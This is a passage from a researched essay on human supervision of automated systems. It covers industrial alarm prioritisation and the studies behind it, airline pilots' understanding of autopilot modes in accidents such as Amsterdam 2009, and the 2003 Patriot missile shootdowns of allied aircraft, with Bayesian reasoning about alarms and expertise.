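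Operators don't do these calculations at the desk, but the rough judgments of an operator with a good mental model will fall in about the same order. She sees many pump switches, so she can learn how often they set off alarms. She may never have seen the fault itself, so she learns much more from experience about harmless alarms than about real ones.

### Why the likeliest fault may have to wait

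The operator also has to consider how much harm a fault could do and how soon. Suppose two alarms go off together. The first has an 83% chance of being real, but the fault would only spoil $10,000 worth of product, and she has an hour to prevent it. The second has a 2% chance of being real, but the fault would destroy a $2 million compressor within five minutes. If she does nothing, the expected losses are:

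first alarm: 0.83 × $10,000 = $8,300

second alarm: 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000

The operator should look at the second alarm first, even though it is probably nothing. She should do so even if the expected losses were equal, because the other alarm can wait.

The alarm an operator checks first may not justify intervening immediately. If stopping the compressor costs $60,000, a 2% chance of losing it is too low to warrant the stop. The operator should take a minute to check another reading, and stop the compressor if that reading raises the chance well above 3%. An intervention with almost no downside, such as closing the block valve at Three Mile Island, makes sense even if a fault is unlikely.

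People don't readily switch between faults. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg (1989) in which people working on one fault would not act on another because they preferred to finish with the first, a habit known as cognitive lockup. Switching has a risk, since an interrupted operator may forget where she was, but cognitive lockup means that a serious fault may have to wait simply because a minor one came first. Eye tracking also showed that people looked at a fault many times before they acted, so an operator who isn't touching anything may be working hard.

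### Priorities set in advance

Engineers can do part of this ranking before anything goes wrong. In a process called alarm rationalisation, they ask what each of a plant's alarms is for, what the operator should do about it, how bad the consequences would be if she did nothing and how long she has to act. They remove alarms that require no action and give the rest a priority, usually shown by colour.

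The two best-known guides are EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for the process industries. Both suggest giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half the alarms were high priority, the label would not help operators choose which to deal with first.

The guides also limit how often alarms should sound. In steady operation, EEMUA 191 rates fewer than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as likely to be too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 similarly gives about six alarms an hour as the acceptable average and about twelve as the most an operator can manage.

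A plant could have 100 alarms in ten minutes and still average fewer than six an hour over the day, so the guides set separate limits for short periods. In EEMUA 191, up to 10 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are definitely excessive. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes and recommends that a plant spend less than 1% of its time in that state.

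Many plants have too many alarms because engineers fear missing a fault more than they fear a false alarm. Suppose they make the alarm in the earlier example more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 20% of fault-free checks. In 10,000 checks with 100 faults, it catches 99 instead of 95. But the number of alarms rises from 590 to 2,079, and the share that are real falls from 16% to about 5%. If the operator gets tired of the alarms and responds to only half, she will catch about 50 faults, far fewer than before.

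Operators lose patience with nuisance alarms. *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, by the engineering consultancy E2G, warns that these alarms can destroy confidence in one alarm or in the whole system. The ISA-18.2 definition includes any alarm that sounds too often or unnecessarily, or stays on after the operator has corrected the problem. IOGP's industry report *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) compares Three Mile Island with the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, where a blowout killed five workers in 2018. The US Chemical Safety Board found that drillers there had switched off the alarm system.

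A milder case comes from Canada's Bruce A nuclear plant. A 1995 review, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers at Ontario Nuclear Plants Asleep at the Switch, Report Says*, found that main-panel alarms were "routinely silenced but not acknowledged", which stopped the horn but left the alarm's window flashing. This may have made some sense, though it looks careless. Stanton points out that some displays keep no record of when an alarm arrived once an operator accepts it and the flashing stops. But a panel full of old flashing windows makes a new one hard to spot.

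Fixed priorities also have a weakness, because they do not change with the state of the plant. According to *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a guide from EPRI, the American electric power industry's research institute, conventional systems produce many meaningless alarms when a plant changes its mode of operation, and these can mask important ones. Engineers can partly solve this by giving each operating mode its own alarm limits, or by grouping alarms that always occur together. In an analysis that Herdt and colleagues cite, two main alarms would have been enough for an alarm flood that lasted three days.

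A fixed system also can't account for what the operator already knows. If she is 95% sure that an alarm is coming, its sound gives her only log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits, of information. If she had put the chance at 1%, the same alarm would give her 6.6 bits. Herdt and colleagues used eye tracking to try to make expected alarms less intrusive. Their software muted an alarm's sound and toned down its visual signal if the person had looked at the reading at least twice in the seconds before the alarm and the reading's behavior had also suggested that an alarm was coming.

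In a test of this system, 24 engineering students with little or no industrial experience had to predict alarms while keeping a water tank between 20% and 60% full. The students preferred the quieter alarms to standard ones but did not control the tank significantly better with them. An operator can look at a reading without understanding it, so in a real plant the system might mute an alarm that the operator needed.

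### The Turin and Dublin experiments

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of prioritised alarms. The 92 participants had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, along with some staff who knew the process. Each person supervised a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The researchers designed the simulation to include nuisance alarms and alarm floods.

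The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first had plain white alarms and paper procedures. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were yellow, orange or red for low, medium or high priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI assistant that detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation.

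Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third and hardest, a temperature control failed and alarms flooded in. They had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time assumed for a field worker to fix the cooling water.

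*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups using data from 87 of the participants. Coloured alarms made little difference to how people handled the first two faults. In the flood, people with coloured alarms made fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor under control for longer (p = 0.002), although their settings were less accurate. On-screen procedures helped people respond faster to the first fault but otherwise changed little.

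The AI assistant had the largest effects. In the first two faults, people who had it reacted and recovered faster, set off fewer alarms and performed better overall. But in the flood, when people needed the most help, the only significant difference was that those with the assistant acknowledged more alarms. The assistant didn't significantly reduce error rates in any of the three faults.

The comparisons involved 96 statistical tests. If none of the tools had any effect, about five tests would still give p < 0.05 by chance. The AI assistant's effect on speed is much too strong to be due to chance, but the lower error rate with coloured alarms could be. Participants' ratings didn't match their performance. The group with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, including the group with the AI assistant.

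The researchers also tried to predict from a participant's behaviour whether she would succeed. They used data that a real plant could record without cameras or sensors, such as reaction time, the number of displays opened and the number of alarms silenced or acknowledged. One method, logistic regression, multiplies each measure by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts it into a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. The other method, a Bayesian network, can still predict the outcome when some of the data are missing. The researchers found some measures that helped predict the outcome and hope that plants could use them to offer an operator help in time.

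Any single measure can mislead, though. The researchers suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that an operator missed the critical one. But in the alarm flood, the group with coloured alarms acknowledged more alarms than the group with white ones and made fewer errors.

Results from students may not carry over to experienced operators, who often know which alarms matter without colour coding. When researchers gave crews in a nuclear simulator several alarm designs, all the crews detected and handled the disturbances, and the designs had few significant effects. The researchers thought that the designs were mostly good and that operators had changed how they gathered information to make up for the differences. Coloured alarms may help most where the operator's mental model is weakest, though the research in Turin and Dublin did not test this by comparing students with professionals.

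### When a good explanation hides a real fault

The knowledge that helps an operator recognize a harmless alarm can also lead her to dismiss a real one. Stanton reports Neville Moray's suggestion that the better an operator knows a system, the less likely she is to notice an abnormal state, because she predicts the readings from experience instead of looking at them. The operators at Three Mile Island did look at the readings, but they dismissed a pipe's high temperature because the valves had already been leaking before the accident.

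Part of deciding which alarms matter is remembering the ones already explained. Suppose an operator puts the chance of a fault at 0.1% because of a pump switch. The first alarm multiplies the odds by 19, raising the chance to about 2%, and she reasonably carries on. A second, independent alarm for the same fault multiplies the odds by 19 again, raising the chance to about 27%. A third raises it to 87%. If she starts again from 0.1% each time, she can dismiss all three without noticing that together they are strong evidence of a fault.

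Three alarms give an operator much more evidence than one only if they are independent. Switching to a new pump might set off all three, in which case the second and third add almost nothing. She can test that explanation by asking what else it predicts. If the switch caused the alarms, they should clear once the new pump is up to speed, so even when she feels sure, she should decide in advance how long to wait before dropping the explanation.

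James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, argued that each serious incident is new, so past experience "counts for little", and that operators get the plant back to safety through luck and laborious reasoning. If he is right, years of learning which alarms to ignore are of little use in a serious incident.

A new accident usually has familiar parts, and an operator who understands them can reason about it even though, as Reason pointed out, she can't rely on having seen the same accident before. Stanton cites studies in which people who reasoned from rules did better with routine failures, while people who reasoned from knowledge of how the system worked did better with new ones. Experience should therefore help with a new accident to the extent that it has improved the operator's understanding, and not just added to the rules she knows.

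In a 1994 study for the NRC, researchers recorded crews from two nuclear plants, up to 11 from each, handling two simulated emergencies. In one, reactor water leaked out through a connected system, and in the other, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. In a number of the 38 cases, the crews worked out what was happening and planned a response to problems that their procedures did not fully cover. But crews in a simulator have every reason to expect trouble, while an operator on a quiet night shift first has to realise that an alarm is not the usual one.

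In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six crews of licensed nuclear operators with displays that show the physical relationships in a plant, such as the balance between water entering and leaving a vessel. An operator using such a display can see that water is being lost before she knows where the leak is. The displays helped crews monitor for unanticipated events but gave no such advantage in other tasks.

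## Airline pilots: long experience that leaves gaps in understanding the autopilot

An airliner's automation changes what it is doing dozens of times in a flight, often without an instruction from the pilots, whereas a reactor can run in the same state for weeks. Airline pilots fly often and take regular tests, so they should understand how the automation works if experience alone can teach it.

### Modes, and changes nobody asked for

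A flight management system is a set of computers and controls that can steer an airliner along a planned route. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods describe how pilots use the one in the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type in a route, with altitudes and speeds for points along it, and in its most automatic modes the system follows these targets in order. If a controller orders a sudden change, the pilot can instead dial a single heading, altitude or speed into a panel. A linked system, the autothrottle, moves the thrust levers.

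A mode determines which target the automation aims for and which controls it uses to reach it. In vertical speed mode, for example, the aircraft climbs at the rate the pilot has chosen. If she chooses a rate that the engines can't sustain, the airspeed falls, and the system automatically switches to "level change" mode, which protects the airspeed and lets the rate of climb drop. This is a sensible safeguard, but the pilot didn't ask for it. The display shows the change as a new abbreviation, with a box around it for about ten seconds.

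Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. Pilots who lack it are prone to automation surprises, in which the aircraft does something they didn't expect and, as far as they know, didn't tell it to do. According to Earl Wiener, who surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, the most common questions in automated cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it did that and what it would do next.

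On simpler machines, a person had to do something to make a mode error, such as pressing a key that meant something else in the current mode. When the automation can change modes by itself, a pilot can also make one by doing nothing. The 1990 crash at Bangalore involved both kinds of error. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already entered, which put the automation into a mode called open descent. The engines went to idle, and the automation did not apply the altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew discovered this ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

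### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it had modes and features they did not understand. Hours on the aircraft seemed to help. The automation still surprised 79% of pilots with less than 1,200 hours, but fewer than half of those with more.

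But pilots can't report gaps they don't know about. So in an experiment published in 1994, Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown automated cockpits, for an average of 1,011 hours. The other six were finishing their conversion course and had no hours in automated cockpits, but they averaged over 5,000 hours of other flying. Each pilot flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor, who acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around problems that pilots had reported, and they asked questions during quiet moments.

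Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. But there were seven other tasks that more than 14 of them got wrong, most of which involved unusual situations or predicting what the automation would do.

In one question, Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. The other four did, but one of them did not know what would happen otherwise. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think of holding them. The pilots only described what they would do, so the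 experiment can't show whether they would have held the levers in a real takeoff.

The researchers also asked pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered a turn to avoid a collision. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, its indicators vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

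Experience helped with some tasks much more than others:

| Problem | Pilots in conversion training (of 6) | Experienced pilots (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not describe how to program a descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Forgot to switch on a mode after entering new targets | 5 | 2 |
| Did not know what happens if the chosen rate of climb is too high | 6 | 5 |
| Had trouble using the route computer to follow a radio bearing away from a beacon | 6 | 7 |
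| Switched on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude | 3 | 5 |

Sarter and Woods do not report the takeoff answers separately for new and experienced pilots. But 16 pilots answered incorrectly and only six were new to the aircraft, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots answered incorrectly.

The experienced pilots were better at choosing a mode to suit the situation. To pick up a radio bearing at low altitude, 13 of the 14 used the quick panel, while five of the six newcomers chose the route computer, which meant more typing with their heads down. The experienced pilots had learned from line flying how to operate the system but much less about how it works, and they did worse than Sarter and Woods had expected from the survey. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

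With only six pilots in one group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Also, 1,011 hours is only a year or two of airline flying, so pilots may need far more.

### Why ordinary flights leave a wrong belief alone

Pilots can avoid most of the autopilot features they don't understand. The 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude, but pilots settled on a few and switched to the simpler panel when things became complicated. This is prudent, but it means they seldom test their beliefs about the other modes.

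A wrong belief can also produce correct predictions for years. Suppose one pilot believes that pulling the thrust levers back always cuts the power, and another knows about the exception below 64 knots. Every normal takeoff goes as both expect. In the odds calculation used earlier for alarms, each normal takeoff multiplies the odds between the two beliefs by 1, because it is equally likely under either. After 5,000 such takeoffs the odds are unchanged, but the first pilot probably feels surer of her belief, because she has been right every time.

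When the automation surprises a pilot, the quickest remedy is often to switch it off. The flight then continues safely, but the pilot never learns what happened.

Pilots are also most likely to miss a mode change when their mental model is wrong. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) describes a study by Randall Mumaw and two colleagues in which pilots failed to look at the mode display during 45% of the automatic changes they expected and 62% of those they did not. In another study, which tracked pilots' eyes on 12 flights, pilots did not look at the display for about 40% of the 512 mode changes.

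### Amsterdam, 2009

Dekker wrote his report for the Dutch Safety Board after a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed on approach to Amsterdam on February 25, 2009, killing nine people. The captain had 10,885 hours on the 737 and was an instructor. A first officer new to the aircraft was flying, and a third pilot was on board as a safety pilot.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one was faulty and read −7 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The crew had noticed a problem with it earlier. They were using the right-hand autopilot and flight computer, which relied on the right altimeter, and the pilots' manuals implied that this was enough protection. But the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter. Boeing's manuals and training materials for pilots did not mention this. Because the reading was −7 feet and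 the flaps were out, the autothrottle went into a mode meant for touchdown and closed the throttles. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

For the first 70 seconds, the crew wanted idle power, because controllers had turned them towards the runway close in and too high, and they had to descend and slow down at the same time. The display showed "RETARD", which also indicates a normal descent mode. The speed should then have stopped falling at the selected 144 knots, but it fell to 107, too slow to stay in the air. During the last 30 seconds, the crew had to notice that the speed had not levelled off while they were also completing the landing checklist.

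Dekker thinks long experience may even have worked against the captain. He cites research showing that misconceptions become harder to change if they work in most circumstances. NASA researchers have also pointed out that a pilot who stays on one aircraft type gets further from the technical training for it. And 737 pilots learn to expect a warning light when something fails, but this fault didn't trigger one. These are plausible reasons why the captain's 10,885 hours might not have helped, but they don't establish what he believed. Dekker admits the data can never fully explain why the crew acted as they did.

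A glance at the airspeed would have been enough to alert the crew, and reading it requires no understanding of altimeters. But pilots look where they expect to find something new, and this crew had good reason to think that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. After the accident, the manufacturer in effect told crews to monitor more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker replies that people are poor at watching reliable machines, and that the advice left the design flaw in place.

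### Strauch's argument: automation, expertise and training

In *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction* (2017), Barry Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, asked why airline crews made identical errors in accidents over a thirty-year period. His companion paper on Bainbridge's ironies describes three such accidents.

In New York in 1984, a faulty autothrottle kept a DC-10 about 30 knots too fast, and the plane ran off the runway. In San Francisco in 2013, a Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway after its speed fell too low, and three people died. No equipment had failed, but after a pilot reduced the thrust by hand, the autothrottle entered a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. In both accidents, as in the one at Amsterdam, the pilots relied on the autothrottle to control the airspeed and did not monitor the speed properly.

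Strauch blames a combination of three factors: manufacturers add more functions than pilots need, the displays can make it hard to see what the automation is doing, and training programmes lack the time and money to make pilots expert in all of it. He calls this an interaction because the effect of each factor depends on the others. Brief training may be adequate for a simple autopilot, and a complicated one may be safe with pilots who know it thoroughly. Strauch based this explanation on a review of accident reports and earlier research. It fits the cases, but he did not measure the three factors separately or the interaction between them.

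There is good evidence that the training is limited. Dekker examined an approved 737 course with ten days of ground school, mostly self-study on a computer. It ended in a 60-question multiple-choice exam, and students received all the questions and correct answers on the first day. Kathy Abbott, co-chair of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study team that reported in 1996, said most pilots learned to handle automation on the job and took about a year to become competent, according to aviation journalist David Learmount. In 2013, the FAA still found that in many cases pilots "train themselves during unsupervised line operations".

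Learning on the job depends on having colleagues who know the answers. Someone who worked on the San Francisco investigation writes, in an account published by Informa Markets, that even the captain's ground instructor had not understood the autothrottle mode involved. Four years after the crash, the same writer asked another 777 captain about the mode and got the wrong answer. Strauch describes a similar case on a cruise ship, where a captain tried to learn the automated navigation system from a staff captain who knew less about it than he thought. Their settings made the ship swing about. The second mate took over the steering and made the swings worse, and 298 people were injured.

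Strauch argues that expertise in flying is separate from expertise in supervising automation, which fits what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. If so, an airline can't infer supervisory expertise from a pilot's logbook. It would have to test for it, for example by asking pilots to predict the automation's next mode in situations they rarely meet, as Sarter and Woods did.

Skill at using automation does not replace flying skill either. The captain of an aircraft that crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had earlier failed two flight tests, passing each on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, which hid his weakness. But the pilot of that aircraft had to control the airspeed by hand. In snow, with no view outside, the captain let the airspeed fall until the aircraft stalled.

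Strauch recommends matching the automation to the expertise that pilots can be expected to have and training them properly in it. At Amsterdam, better training would have helped only if the instructors had known about the left altimeter. The pilots' manuals didn't mention it, so correcting the design or the manuals had to come first.

### The rescues that accident reports leave out

Strauch's cases all ended badly, so they can't show how often pilots catch the same problem in time or whether experience protects a crew. Suppose a problem like the one at Amsterdam occurs 90,000 times with an experienced crew and 10,000 times with a new one. If experienced crews crash once in 1,000 times and new crews once in 100, there will be 90 crashes with experienced crews and 100 with new ones. Experienced crews would account for 47% of the crashes even though experience had cut the risk by 90%.

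On earlier flights of the aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam, crews noticed the same altimeter fault and took over by hand. One of the pilots didn't report it because no warning had appeared. These pilots could cope without fully diagnosing the fault, but the next crew learned nothing from their experience.

Strauch also notes that accidents have become rarer as automation has spread. In the early 1980s, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote his companion paper in 2017, the most recent fatal airline accident there was the one in San Francisco four years earlier. Given this decline, three similar accidents in thirty years are weak evidence of a growing danger. The decline doesn't show that gaps in pilots' understanding are harmless, though, because warnings of nearby terrain and other aircraft, better training and more reliable equipment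 all contributed to it.

Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, in *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), collected pilots' accounts of interventions that did not end in a crash. The researchers, from the University of Southampton and a British defence laboratory, interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial operators. The pilots had flown such drones for an average of 527 hours, and most had also flown crewed aircraft. Each described one intervention that the pilot had initiated and one that the system had prompted.

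Three of the nine interventions that pilots began themselves dealt with a failure that the system had not yet reported. In the others, pilots avoided bad weather or other aircraft, or corrected a data-entry mistake. Pilots said they often noticed trouble because the drone did something they had not predicted, such as descending when it should have stayed level. A good mental model should help pilots notice trouble in this way, but accident reports seldom record it.

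When the researchers categorized the pilots' remarks, the most common categories were what the displays showed (215 mentions) and what the drone was doing (197). The pilots' most common reason for distrusting the automation was not knowing enough about how it worked. Their most common reason for trusting it was having seen it work before, including after a failure. One pilot said he would not have trusted the aircraft at the time "because I don't know what it's doing". Some pilots, particularly those who had flown crewed aircraft, intervened after a fault because they did not trust a drone to carry on safely. The interviews can't show whether the drone would have coped by itself, so it is unclear whether this is good or bad transfer.

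The study provides limited evidence because it relies on nine people's memories. The interviewers asked set questions about each theme, so the number of mentions partly reflects the questions. A second researcher independently sorted about a tenth of the remarks and agreed only moderately with the first (κ = 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement). The study also left out every intervention that ended in a crash, which gives it the opposite bias to Strauch's.

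Data from ordinary flights would avoid both biases. Airlines already analyse flight recorder data for problems such as descending too fast towards an airport. They could also use it to measure how often the airspeed drops below its target with the autothrottle on, how quickly the crew steps in, and whether crews with more hours on the aircraft step in sooner.

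## Patriot missile crews, 2003: drilled to operate the system but not to question it

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Airline pilots fly most weeks, but a Patriot crew may go through a whole war without firing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times the system showed an enemy missile that did not exist, and the soldiers supervising it believed the missile was real.

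### Two ways to fire

A battery's radar detects objects, which soldiers call tracks, and its computer classifies them by speed, course and other features. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. A tactical control officer and an assistant supervise the system from a van, and a third soldier handles communications. A tactical director at battalion level coordinates several batteries.

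John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the lower sky, which is more crowded and ambiguous. Early studies, some by Hawley, found Patriot's software too "brittle" to use in automatic mode against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual situations unreliably. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use that mode.

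This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Hawley recalls that the Army came home very pleased with the system. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but it persuaded nobody. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic mode the default.

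### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that its flight path then matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered every such missile in the world, not just those Iraq might have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

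The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF set had a fault that its crew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

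The computer already used the lack of a reply as one criterion for classifying a track as a missile. The missing reply may have looked to the crew like confirmation of that classification, so they could easily have counted the same evidence twice.

The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, which is hardly enough for the further check that a minute would allow. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

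### The F-18

After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had units put their launchers on standby, which left the system in automatic mode but unable to fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion command post also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile heading for its own position. According to an official summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

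According to Hawley, the tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. This was a failure of mode awareness much like those of airline pilots.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. There was no ballistic missile for the Patriot interceptor to hit, but when its seeker switched on, it locked on to one of the F/A-18s. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

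The official summary differs on one point, stating that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts may describe the same order, because Hawley agrees that bringing the launchers to ready amounted to an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

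The batteries' matching reports may have been weaker evidence than they seemed, because the same interference could have caused both. The command post made its designation after the first battery's report, so the designation was not clearly independent either.

### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. That is an error rate of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. The interval assumes that the engagements were independent, but the first shootdown of an allied aircraft changed how units operated before the second. The error rate also leaves out any false tracks that crews recognised and did not engage, and those cases would best show whether experience helped.

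The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the amount of friendly traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one flight in 20,000, it would report about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. About 18% of its missile reports would then be false, even though it identified 99.995% of friendly flights correctly.

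Most crews will rarely or never see a missile, so they learn little about how far to trust such a system when it reports one. This is true even if they have watched it identify thousands of flights correctly and reasonably concluded that it is reliable.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent several months reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the problem to decisions made long before the war.

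As in Bainbridge's account, engineers had left operators the tasks they could not automate, without checking whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this warning did not reach crews' training or procedures. Crews learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which Hawley calls naive trust. It encouraged complacency (checking a machine less than its actual reliability warrants) and automation bias (following its advice, or failing to act because it gave no alert, despite other available evidence).

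The Army trained crews for air battles much as it trained them to set up the equipment, as a routine to carry out correctly. Its own board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. Crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. Hawley calls this "experiosclerosis", Klein and Pierce's word for experience that hardens into routine. The drills had not taught crews when the computer might be wrong.

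Crews also had little time to learn this on the job. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, and after 1991 it reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it takes several years of full-time work just to become competent at such a job, and that the Army's personnel system seldom leaves people in one position that long.

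The warning in Hawley's 1992 paper supports his diagnosis. A specialist from the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But he also had a theory before the accidents happened, and he never compared expert crews with ordinary ones facing the same false track. He concedes that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often they will make them.

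### Would better crews have made a difference?

Crew expertise may have mattered less than equipment and rules. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and crew training was only part of one of them. The others included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the faulty IFF set and the aircraft's route. The battery was also short of communications equipment, still in transit from the United States, and could contact its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

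The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board included operators' trust in the software under this last shortfall, but cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

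This explanation is stronger for the Tornado. The British board concluded that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement, so a working IFF would have saved the aircraft even with the same crew. A more expert crew with the same equipment might have known that the criteria were broad and waited for the track to change course. But they would have had to hold fire while what looked like a missile came toward them, with little information about friendly traffic.

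Knowledge mattered more directly in the second case. If Hawley's account is right, the F/A-18 would probably have survived had the tactical director remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode. But a separate control for authorising fire would also have protected the aircraft, without relying on anyone's memory.

### What Hawley recommended and what the Army did

Hawley's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign the system and its chain of command so that soldiers really make the firing decisions, and that it reconsider how much expertise those soldiers need. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control and to train on confusing scenarios that contain surprises.

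Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, distinguished routine expertise, which is enough when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when the automation is unreliable or the situation is unfamiliar. Adaptive expertise has to build on a sound knowledge of the routine. They recommended realistic practice with clear standards and detailed feedback, but named short training, frequent job changes and trainees' motivation as obstacles.

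The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, made the quickest change. After the second shootdown, it barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask. No more missiles came during the war, so the rule was never tested against one.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to explicitly approve each engagement. It also tried out a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because two people in a van were no longer enough to run an air battle. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications.

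After these changes, crews still shot down friendly aircraft far too often in exercises when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. Hawley observed that the test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. But crews also had to deal with dropped tracks and lost network connections, so the test supports both explanations of the shootdowns.

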